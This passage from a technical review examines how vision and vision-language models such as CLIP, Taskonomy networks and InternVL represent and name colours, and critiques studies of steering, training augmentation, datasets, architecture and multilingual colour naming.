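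In a second task, closer to a test of colour similarity, the model chose which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most like a target colour. The researchers measured its confidence as the gap between the score of its chosen answer and the average score of the others. Cosine similarities between the colour directions predicted this confidence better than distances in HSV hue did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. They were not consistently better at predicting which square the model chose.

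HSV hue is a weak baseline here because equal steps in it don't look equally different to people. If CIEDE2000 predicted confidence as well as the model's own directions did, that would be evidence of a fairly human-like colour space, while a worse prediction would mean that the models arrange colours in their own way.

### Written words and seen colours in CLIP

CLIP shows that a model can have colour information and still give the wrong name. For *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) made 440,000 pictures of a coloured shape on a coloured background and had CLIP choose the colour word that fitted best. CLIP named the object's colour correctly 83 per cent of the time when both object and background were chromatic, but less than 0.2 per cent of the time when the object was black, white or grey and the background was chromatic. In the second case, it nearly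 always gave the colour of the background.

The model can name greys to some extent. When a black, white or grey object was on a background that was also black, white or grey, it chose the object's colour 74 per cent of the time. When one of the two is chromatic, the model seems to favour the chromatic colour. Akbarinia's comparison of CLIP with people used only chromatic chips, so it couldn't have revealed this fault.

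The second fault appeared in a Stroop test, which uses colour words printed in the wrong colour. On a white background, CLIP gave the colour of the letters for 16.7 per cent of the pictures and the written word for 81.1 per cent. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the colour of the letters for only 2.35 per cent.

To look for a cause, Arias and colleagues recorded which Stroop pictures most strongly activated each unit in CLIP's image encoder. They found many units that respond to written text, especially in the deepest layers. A smaller number respond to one colour whether it appears as a word, as the colour of the letters or as the background. These units appeared in the early layers, which is surprising because early units usually respond to small, simple features, not whole words.

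The researchers changed the pictures but nothing inside CLIP, so they can't tell whether the text units cause the reading errors or whether the shared colour units contribute to correct names. The obvious next step is to silence each group of units and repeat the test.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, changed CLIP's embeddings, though not by silencing units. They first confirmed the bias on 90 conflicting pictures. CLIP identified the written word in 97.8 per cent of them and the colour of the letters in about 20 per cent. When they scrambled the letters into nonsense, about 78 per cent of its answers matched the colour of the letters. The colour information must therefore reach the embedding, at least when there is no competing colour word.

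They then compared distances between embeddings and found that adding different words to coloured pictures pushed the embeddings further apart than adding different colours to pictures of words did. The comparison may favour words somewhat, because the pictures without text were solid blocks of colour, whereas the colour in a picture of a word fills only the letters.

Finally, Teker and colleagues steered the embeddings. Steering along directions related to the word reliably changed which description CLIP scored highest, while steering along directions related to colour had far less effect. They infer that the feature with the stronger and more separable directions has more influence on the answer.

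Colour steering worked well for Savietto and colleagues, but their setup differed from the CLIP test. Their photographs weren't designed to pair a colour with a conflicting written colour word, and they edited the whole sequence of embeddings that a language model then uses, whereas CLIP compares a single embedding with a set of phrases. The effect of a colour direction probably depends on what else is in the picture and on what the rest of the model does with the embedding.

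### Moving a colour across the boundary

The interventions so far replace one colour with another or set colour against something else. The most direct test of whether a model shares human colour categories would be to shift the model's internal representation of a colour gradually from green to blue and find where the name changes.

The researcher first picks patches that people reliably call green or blue, and averages the model's embeddings for each group, which gives two points, g and b. She takes the embedding h of a green patch, computes

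h(t) = h + t (b − g)

for values of t from 0 to 1 in small steps, and lets the rest of the model run each time. At every step she records the probabilities of "green" and "blue". The flip point is the value of t at which they are equal.

To compare this with people, she needs to know which real colour each value of t corresponds to. For any patch x, its position along the same line is

p(x) = (φ(x) − g) · (b − g) / |b − g|²

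which is 0 at g and 1 at b. She then finds the patch that people call green half the time and blue half the time. If that patch is at 0.5 and the model flips at 0.8, the model's green extends further along this line than people's does. If both are at 0.5, the signal that controls the name changes over where people's names do.

In the four-chip example, three models named every chip alike but placed chip 2, a green, at different distances from the boundary with blue at 1.5. The distance was 0.1 in model B, 0.5 in A and 1.3 in C. Pushing chip 2 towards blue by 0.3 would therefore change its name to blue in B but leave it green in A and C.

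People can't be steered as a model can, but they do name some colour chips less consistently than others. If a model's categories are like people's, the chips that people disagree about should change name first as the steering gets stronger, and the best examples of each colour should change last. Steering also shouldn't make the model call a yellow-green chip purple, as it might if the steering direction had other colours mixed into it.

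The human boundary between green and blue needs to be measured as carefully as the model's. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (2026), which uses the COLIBRI survey data, reports that green covers hues from 55.5 to 151.5 degrees and blue from 199.5 to 255, with cyan and light blue in between. The transition from green to the neighbouring colour spans 47 degrees on the blue side and 19 on the yellow side. Since no single hue marks the human boundary, the researcher should compare the whole spread of answers. If the model can answer only "green" or "blue", the people must have the same two choices.

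A straight path between two hues is also a problem, because hues form a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle with hues spaced as in HSV, pure green and pure blue would be 120 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would be at half the circle's radius. That point wouldn't represent vivid turquoise, so the model might call it grey or give an answer that means little.

Following the loop avoids this but creates another difficulty. If the researcher replaces the whole embedding with that of a turquoise patch, this amounts to showing the model a turquoise patch, which is an ordinary naming test. She would instead have to change only the part of the embedding that carries hue, for example in the embedding of a photograph of a green mug. As controls, she would also need pushes of the same size, some in random directions and some from one green to another.

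No published study appears to have tested whether changing a vision model's internals changes the colour names it gives. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) comes close by intervening inside an image generator to shift the generated colour in fine steps, for instance from red to magenta. But the generator outputs pictures, so the study doesn't test colour names.

UKP Lab's notebook *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL* shifts activity in a vision-language model 85 per cent of the way from blue to red. The hue read by a linear decoder trained to predict RGB values moves from 240 degrees to 349.4, which UKP Lab treats as a sign that hue is causally encoded.

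The arithmetic alone guarantees that result. The decoder fits its training data perfectly, so it maps blue to (0, 0, 1) and red to (1, 0, 0). Because it is linear, it must map the mixture to (0.85, 0, 0.15), a hue of 349.4 degrees. Even random numbers would give the same answer if the decoder could fit them perfectly. The edited activity also never goes back into Qwen2.5-VL, so the experiment can't show what the model would have called the colour.

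## How do training data, training task and architecture change a model's colour space?

The training task and the changes researchers make to the pictures' colours during training have the clearest effects on how a model represents colour. Training data probably matter too, but the largest study of them does not separate their effect from that of the model's design. Architecture seems to matter less, though few researchers have tested it on its own.

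Any two published models usually differ in training data, training task and architecture. To measure the effect of one, a researcher has to hold the other two fixed, which generally means training several models from scratch. That is expensive, so most researchers compare existing models.

### One design, one set of pictures, 24 tasks

The best-controlled test of the training task's effect uses Taskonomy, a collection of 24 networks released in 2018. All have the same ResNet50 encoder architecture and learnt from the same set of about four million pictures, mostly of indoor scenes, but each learnt a different task, such as classifying objects, estimating depth or reproducing its own input. Akbarinia tested all 24 on the odd-one-out task with pairs of focal colours and ranked them by each network's best-performing layer.

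The best network agreed with people on 82 per cent of the 209 chips, and the worst on 16 per cent, barely above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as recognising objects or scenes, scored highest, followed by those trained on 3D tasks, such as estimating depth. Networks trained on 2D tasks, such as removing noise, scored lowest, and all of them fell below the RGB baseline of 68 per cent. A network trained to find the edges of objects in three dimensions had human-like categories, but one trained to find edges in the flat picture did not.

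The 2D networks' mismatch extends beyond close calls between neighbouring categories. When Akbarinia compared how often each focal colour beat each of the others, most networks' results correlated with one another at about 0.65, but the 2D networks' results correlated less with the rest.

Akbarinia tested only one network for each task, and random starting weights can noticeably change what a network learns. The probe was trained five times to allow for this, but the networks weren't retrained. A gap of a few points between neighbours in the ranking therefore means little, though a gap of 66 points is hard to explain by chance.

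These results also suggest that object recognition has no special link with colour categories, since scene classification was among the tasks that produced human-like ones. De Vries and colleagues, however, had found that a network trained to tell natural scenes from man-made ones did not divide hues as people do. Perhaps sorting scenes into two kinds requires less colour information than sorting them into many.

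The training images may matter as well. The ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 14 points below the best Taskonomy network, which has the same architecture. But the two differ in both the images they saw and how they were trained, so the gap can't be attributed to either one.

### Reconstruction wins one ranking and loses another

Autoencoding, in which a network compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, was one of the tasks that did not produce human-like categories in Taskonomy. But masked autoencoders, which also rebuild pixels, came closest to the human reference in Igali and Shamoi's comparison.

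The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Akbarinia scored how well models' colour categories match people's, while the masked autoencoders in Igali and Shamoi's study led only on graded similarity. They had no clear lead on that study's two category measures, so their categories may not be especially human-like either.

That can't be the whole explanation, because an encoder that preserved RGB values should score about 68 per cent on Akbarinia's test, and the autoencoders did much worse. A network can keep everything it needs to rebuild a picture and still arrange the colours in a way that doesn't suit the test. If it stored lightness on a much larger scale than hue, for example, the probe might group a dark green with a dark red. This is a guess, because Akbarinia doesn't report which chips the 2D networks got wrong.

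The two tasks also differ more than their names suggest. An ordinary autoencoder receives the whole picture, so it can do well by passing local detail through. A masked autoencoder normally receives about a quarter of the picture and has to fill in the rest. Having learnt something about bananas helps it complete a half-hidden one, which makes the task closer to the semantic tasks at the top of the Taskonomy ranking.

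The networks and training images differed too. Masked autoencoders are transformers and are usually trained on ImageNet, while the Taskonomy autoencoder is a convolutional network trained on indoor scenes. It would be worth running both kinds of autoencoder through both tests, which apparently nobody has done. If the masked autoencoders also fell below the RGB baseline on Akbarinia's test, the choice of measure would explain most of the conflict. If they scored well, the explanation would have to be the masking, the images or the network.

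### Adding language

Training a network with captions changes its task and usually also the images it learns from. Besides sharpening existing colour divisions, language could align different networks, so that their colour categories settle at the same hues. Gokan and Shapiro looked for this second effect in their 21 networks.

They report that it does. The networks trained with language agreed with one another about colour categories after very little training, and longer training added subtler distinctions. These networks' colour representations also changed more gradually from layer to layer, which fits Akbarinia's finding that agreement with people fell less steeply through CLIP's layers.

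But the networks could agree with one another without agreeing with people, and the abstract doesn't mention any human data. It also doesn't specify whether the networks with and without language shared an architecture or a set of pictures. The language networks might have agreed only because they were trained on similar collections of web pictures. A better test would train the same encoder twice on the same captioned pictures, once with all colour words deleted from the captions. Any difference between the two encoders would then come from the colour words, apart from random variation between training runs.

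### Teaching a network to ignore colour

Much self-supervised training includes a step that works directly against colour. The training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, and the network learns to give them similar embeddings. One such method, SimSiam, minimises

L = −½ [cos(p₁, z₂) + cos(p₂, z₁)]

where z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings of the two copies, and a small extra network computes p₁ from z₁ and p₂ from z₂. The loss is lowest when each copy's embedding can be predicted from the other's.

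The usual alterations include random conversion to greyscale and colour jitter, which randomly shifts hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. If one copy shows a red car and the other a blue or grey one, any part of the embedding that depends on hue makes the copies harder to match, so training tends to remove it. Researchers alter the colours because a network could otherwise match the copies by colour and learn little about shape.

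*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) changed only this step. The researchers trained the same small network on the same pictures (CIFAR-100, tiny photographs of 100 kinds of thing) with different colour alterations. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to recognise either the same 100 kinds of thing or 102 kinds of flower. Their own alternative, Planckian jitter, recolours each picture as if the light had changed, from a warm 3,000 kelvin to a cool 15,000, and also varies brightness and contrast.

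| Colour alterations during training | 100 kinds of thing | 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Colour jitter and greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Colour jitter without greyscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |

The standard colour alterations improved accuracy on general objects and reduced it on flowers, where colour is a better clue. Colour jitter without greyscale gave almost the same accuracy as no colour alteration, so greyscale seems to be responsible for most of both effects. There is no result for greyscale alone, however, so the effects may depend on combining it with jitter.

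The researchers also counted the units in the last layer that respond to colour, using the index

α = 1 − Σw′ / Σw

Here w is a unit's response to each of the picture regions that excite it most, and w′ is its response to the same region in greyscale. A unit that responds equally to both has an α of 0. Zini and colleagues treat units with an α above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and those below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. Standard training produced far fewer colour-sensitive units than training with Planckian jitter, and removing greyscale from standard training restored many of them.

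The effect on accuracy is less consistent at higher resolution. With a larger network trained on full-size ImageNet pictures, Planckian jitter did better on textures (77.4 per cent against 71.4) and slightly better on birds, but worse on flowers (90.3 against 93.2). The researchers suggest that shape and texture are enough to identify flowers when the pictures show more detail. If so, accuracy on flowers is a poor measure of how much colour information an embedding holds.

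A second experiment, in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), varied the strength of the jitter and estimated how much information a network's embeddings carried about the mix of colours in each picture. Stronger jitter left less colour information in the embeddings, and those with less of it worked less well for recognising flowers and food.

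These are some of the best-controlled results on training and colour, but neither experiment compared the networks with people. A network that has lost most of its colour information probably can't match human similarity judgements closely, but a network that keeps it may not match them either.

The results suggest another reason why masked autoencoders showed higher agreement than DINOv2 in Igali and Shamoi's comparison. DINOv2's training includes colour jitter and greyscale, while masked autoencoders normally train on pictures that are only cropped and flipped. DINOv2's lower agreement may therefore have little to do with the difference between self-distillation and reconstruction. Training a masked autoencoder with colour jitter, or DINOv2 without it, would distinguish between the two explanations.

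### Street scenes, sea life and grey pets

Colour jitter alters the colours of training pictures, but researchers can also choose pictures whose colours are already unusual. Hernández-Cámara, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks*, trained networks to label each pixel of a picture with the kind of object it belongs to. They used three sets of pictures: streets in daylight, bluish underwater scenes, and photographs of pets converted to greyscale.

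They then recoloured the test pictures as if under different lights and recorded how far the light could move from white, in each direction, before performance changed by 3, 5 or 10 per cent. They compared each network's resulting region of tolerance with the MacAdam ellipse around white. In people, that ellipse is long in the yellow-blue direction and short in the red-green one, so people need a larger shift to notice a change towards yellow or blue than one towards red or green.

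Only the networks trained on daylight streets had a region oriented like the human one. The other networks tolerated larger shifts, and their regions didn't match the human one in shape. This held for both architectures tested, a standard U-Net and a version with divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours, as happens in the brain. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training pictures may matter more than the architecture.

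The evidence for that is limited. The picture sets differ in colour, content and number of object types, so a network trained on underwater pictures might tolerate changes of light because fish are easy to recognise by shape. The two architectures are also similar, so the small effect of switching between them is weak evidence about architecture in general.

One of the study's own results shows architecture having a sizeable effect on how much a network depends on colour. The two daylight networks had learnt from the same pictures, but on greyscale versions of the streets the standard U-Net's overlap score fell from 0.77 to 0.54, while the score of the version with normalisation fell only from 0.78 to 0.68.

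Tolerance of colour changes is also different from colour discrimination. A network can still label a road correctly under bluish light while its embeddings encode the blue. People similarly recognise a white shirt at dusk. A simpler experiment would train the same network on the same streets with their colours altered in several ways, then measure its colour distances directly.

### 162 models and their picture collections

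The comparison with the widest range of training collections is *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (August 2026). It uses the 480 colours of a board game in which players match words to colours. The researchers asked 325 people, most of them young Spanish speakers, to pick a colour for each of 15 words from a list of 100, which included "banana", "ruby" and "hope". They excluded nine people who reported a colour deficiency.

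Researchers tested 162 image-text models by embedding each word and 480 colours, then taking the colour most similar to the word. The choice counted as a failure if it fell outside the region that should contain 95 per cent of human answers. By the same test, individual people failed 11 per cent of the time for foods and 20 per cent for pop culture. Some families of models did better than people on concrete words. For example, MobileCLIP models failed on 3.6 per cent of minerals, against 15 per cent for people. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model's single best guess can sit in the middle of the human answers, while individual people's answers scatter around it.

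Models trained on filtered or privately owned datasets failed less often than those trained on LAION, a huge dataset scraped from the web. The group trained on two older datasets, YFCC and CC, failed most often. The researchers conclude that careful data selection matters more than quantity.

The grouping only weakly supports that conclusion. The worst group has only three models, all older convolutional networks trained on 12 or 15 million pictures, compared with 400 million or more for LAION. The amount of data or the architecture could explain their scores as easily as how the pictures were selected. Every SigLIP model in the list was trained on Google's WebLI collection, and every MobileCLIP model on filtered collections, either versions of DataComp or DFN, so good scores for those collections partly reflect those two designs. The grouping also puts CommonPool, the raw collection from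 which DataComp was filtered, together with Meta's selected data.

Seven of the listed models allow a much better test. They have the same ViT-B/16 encoder and the same amount of training, and differ mainly in the filter that selected their training pictures from one large pool. The study does not report separate failure rates for these seven, but it does list how each model responds to meaningless input, such as the invented word "Glimborp". Two tended to choose the greyest colour on the board, one tended to choose blue, and the other four had no consistent preference.

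The labels are too unstable to show that the filters are responsible. The list includes two versions of a ViT-B/32 encoder trained on LAION, one after 31 passes through the data and one after 32. The researchers class the earlier version as having no consistent preference and the later one as falling back on a particular colour. If one more pass can change the label, so can small differences between training runs. The failure rates on real words would be a better basis for comparison, and anyone could calculate them from the published results.

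The greyest colour was also the most common choice for some real words, including "toad" and "apple". The researchers think models fall back on it when they have no strong association. But "apple" is a common word, and captions about the computer company might explain its greyness just as well. Most human participants chose yellow for "tractor", which the researchers attribute to a popular Spanish song. Some of the models' failures on such words therefore reflect a difference in culture.

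### Do models have the wrong amount of confidence?

When the same study tested each model's five best colours for a word, failure rates rose sharply, to between 21 and 71 per cent depending on the kind of word and the family of models. The researchers conclude that the models' range of associations does not reflect the variety of human ones. If so, this matters because a model could have the right best example of a colour and still spread its confidence too widely or too narrowly.

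However, their test, Hotelling's T², compares only the average positions of the five colours and the human answers, not their spreads. A model would pass if its five colours were tightly bunched at the human average, and might pass if they were scattered widely around it.

The five-colour test is also stricter than the single-colour test. For a word with 30 human answers, a single choice fails if it lies more than about 2.4 units from the human average, and the average of five choices fails if it lies more than about 1.3 units away. A unit is roughly one standard deviation of the human answers. A model whose choices are all off by two units in the same direction therefore passes the first test and fails the second. The study plots both results against the same human failure rate, which comes from single answers. If the test's assumptions held, five people chosen at random would fail the five-colour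 test only about 5 per cent of the time.

The models' averages therefore clearly differ from the human ones, but the study doesn't show whether the models spread their confidence over too few colours or too many. Testing this would require converting a model's similarity scores for all 480 colours into probabilities and comparing their spread with that of the human answers. The result would depend on the temperature used in the conversion, and the temperature that CLIP-type models learn during training would be a natural choice.

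### The same colours in ten languages

A model can name the colours in the same picture differently when the question is in another language. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa and colleagues translated their naming prompt into nine languages besides English and counted the terms that every model used in each language.

| Language | Terms used by every model |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
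| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

They attribute the differences to training data, which contain far more English and Chinese than other languages. Related languages don't have similar numbers of shared terms (Spanish has almost twice as many as Italian), which fits that explanation better than one based on the languages themselves.

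The counts are a rough measure, though, because a term drops off the list if a single model fails to use it. One model with poor Korean can therefore shrink the Korean list, as the researchers acknowledge. The German list lacks "grün" and the Italian list lacks "verde", the ordinary words for green, although green is the most frequent colour in the Italian answers and the second most frequent in the German ones. Either one model hardly ever used the word, or the matching of answers missed it. Either way, the list understates the colour vocabulary of most of the models.

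The human baseline is also missing. Languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have, so equal counts would not be the right target even if the training data were perfectly balanced.

In most models of this kind, the image encoder processes the picture without the question. A blue square therefore has the same embedding whether the question is in Chinese or in French, and the differences between languages arise later. Unbalanced text can distort a model's colour vocabulary without affecting the encoder's colour space.

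### What a first layer can do with colour

Architecture has the least room to make a difference in the first layer, at least for plain patches of colour. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small region. In a plain patch every pixel has the same RGB values, so the sum reduces to

h = r·R + g·G + b·B + c

where r is the total of the unit's weights for red, g and b are the totals for green and blue, and c is a constant. A unit with r = 0.5, g = −0.5 and b = 0 gives zero for any grey, a positive number for reds and a negative one for greens. It is a simple version of the eye's opponent signals.

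Units like this let a network encode photographs efficiently. The red, green and blue values of pixels in photographs rise and fall together, because most of the variation is in brightness, so encoding each one separately would be redundant. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues cite earlier work by Buchsbaum and Gottschalk, who found that the most efficient uncorrelated signals for natural colours were brightness, red against green, and yellow against blue. If networks learn these units for the same reason, the first layer's colour coding would depend mostly on the training pictures.

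The formula also limits what a first layer can represent. Put the r, g and b of every unit into a matrix W with three columns. The squared distance between the responses to two plain colours x and y is

|Wx − Wy|² = (x − y)ᵀ WᵀW (x − y)

WᵀW is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, so six numbers determine it. The first layer of a ViT-B/32 has over two million weights, but its map of plain colours depends only on those six numbers. The layer can stretch or squash the RGB cube, but a given step in RGB changes its output by the same amount wherever in the cube the step starts. It therefore can't compress all the greens while spreading out the colours at the edge of green, as a colour category would require. This would explain why Akbarinia found no human-like categories in any first layer.

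Categories become possible once a non-linear function is applied to a unit's output. In many convolutional networks, this function sets negative numbers to zero. The unit described above would then give zero for both pure green and yellowish green, merging them, while still separating red from orange. In a standard transformer, the first such function comes later, after the network has begun to combine information from different parts of the picture.

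Gokan and Shapiro attribute the cyan, magenta and yellow categories they found in first layers to efficient coding of the input. They inferred these categories from how well a layer separates neighbouring hues, but the hues were evenly spaced in CIELUV, a nonlinear transformation of RGB. Even a layer that only stretches RGB would therefore separate some neighbours better than others, which was also a problem in the macaque experiments. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output through skip connections, had different first-layer categories. The skip connections come after the first layer in these networks, so they must have acted through training, by changing what it was useful for the first layer to learn.

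### Convolutional networks and transformers

Akbarinia's two ImageNet classifiers were trained on the same task with the same pictures, but the transformer's agreement with people was eight points higher than the convolutional network's. Layers also differed less in how they graded colours in the transformers than in the convolutional networks.

An eight-point difference is small compared with the 66 points that separated the Taskonomy tasks. It also may not come from the architecture, because transformers and convolutional networks are usually trained differently, including with different image augmentations. Akbarinia used one pretrained network of each kind.

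Other comparisons suggest the same conclusion, but they don't isolate architecture any better. In Ehab and colleagues' test of colour thresholds, a convolutional network from 2014 did about as well as much newer encoders. A fair test would train several copies of each design on the same pictures, altered in the same ways, because a single copy of each can't show whether a difference of eight points is larger than the usual difference between two training runs.

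### Changing only the language model

A vision-language model's architecture includes a language model as well as an image encoder. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested the language model's influence with four InternVL models, which have 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All four have the same image encoder design and training strategy, so they differ mainly in their language models.

The colour names changed considerably with model size. The 21 terms that all the models share made up 73 per cent of the smallest model's answers, 60 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's and 79 per cent of the largest model's. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of the smallest model's answers and 3 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's. Because the use of shared terms fell and then rose, these results do not suggest that larger language models steadily become more or less precise about colour.

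*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* describes the encoder as identical in all four models. If training the complete models also updated the encoder, as is common in this kind of training, the encoders would share a design and starting weights but not final weights, and the experiment would not fully isolate the effect of the language model. Comparing the four encoders' embeddings of the same 957 colours would show whether the encoders differ. If the embeddings were the same, the share of "brown" answers could fall from 10 to 3 per cent without any change in the encoder's colour space.
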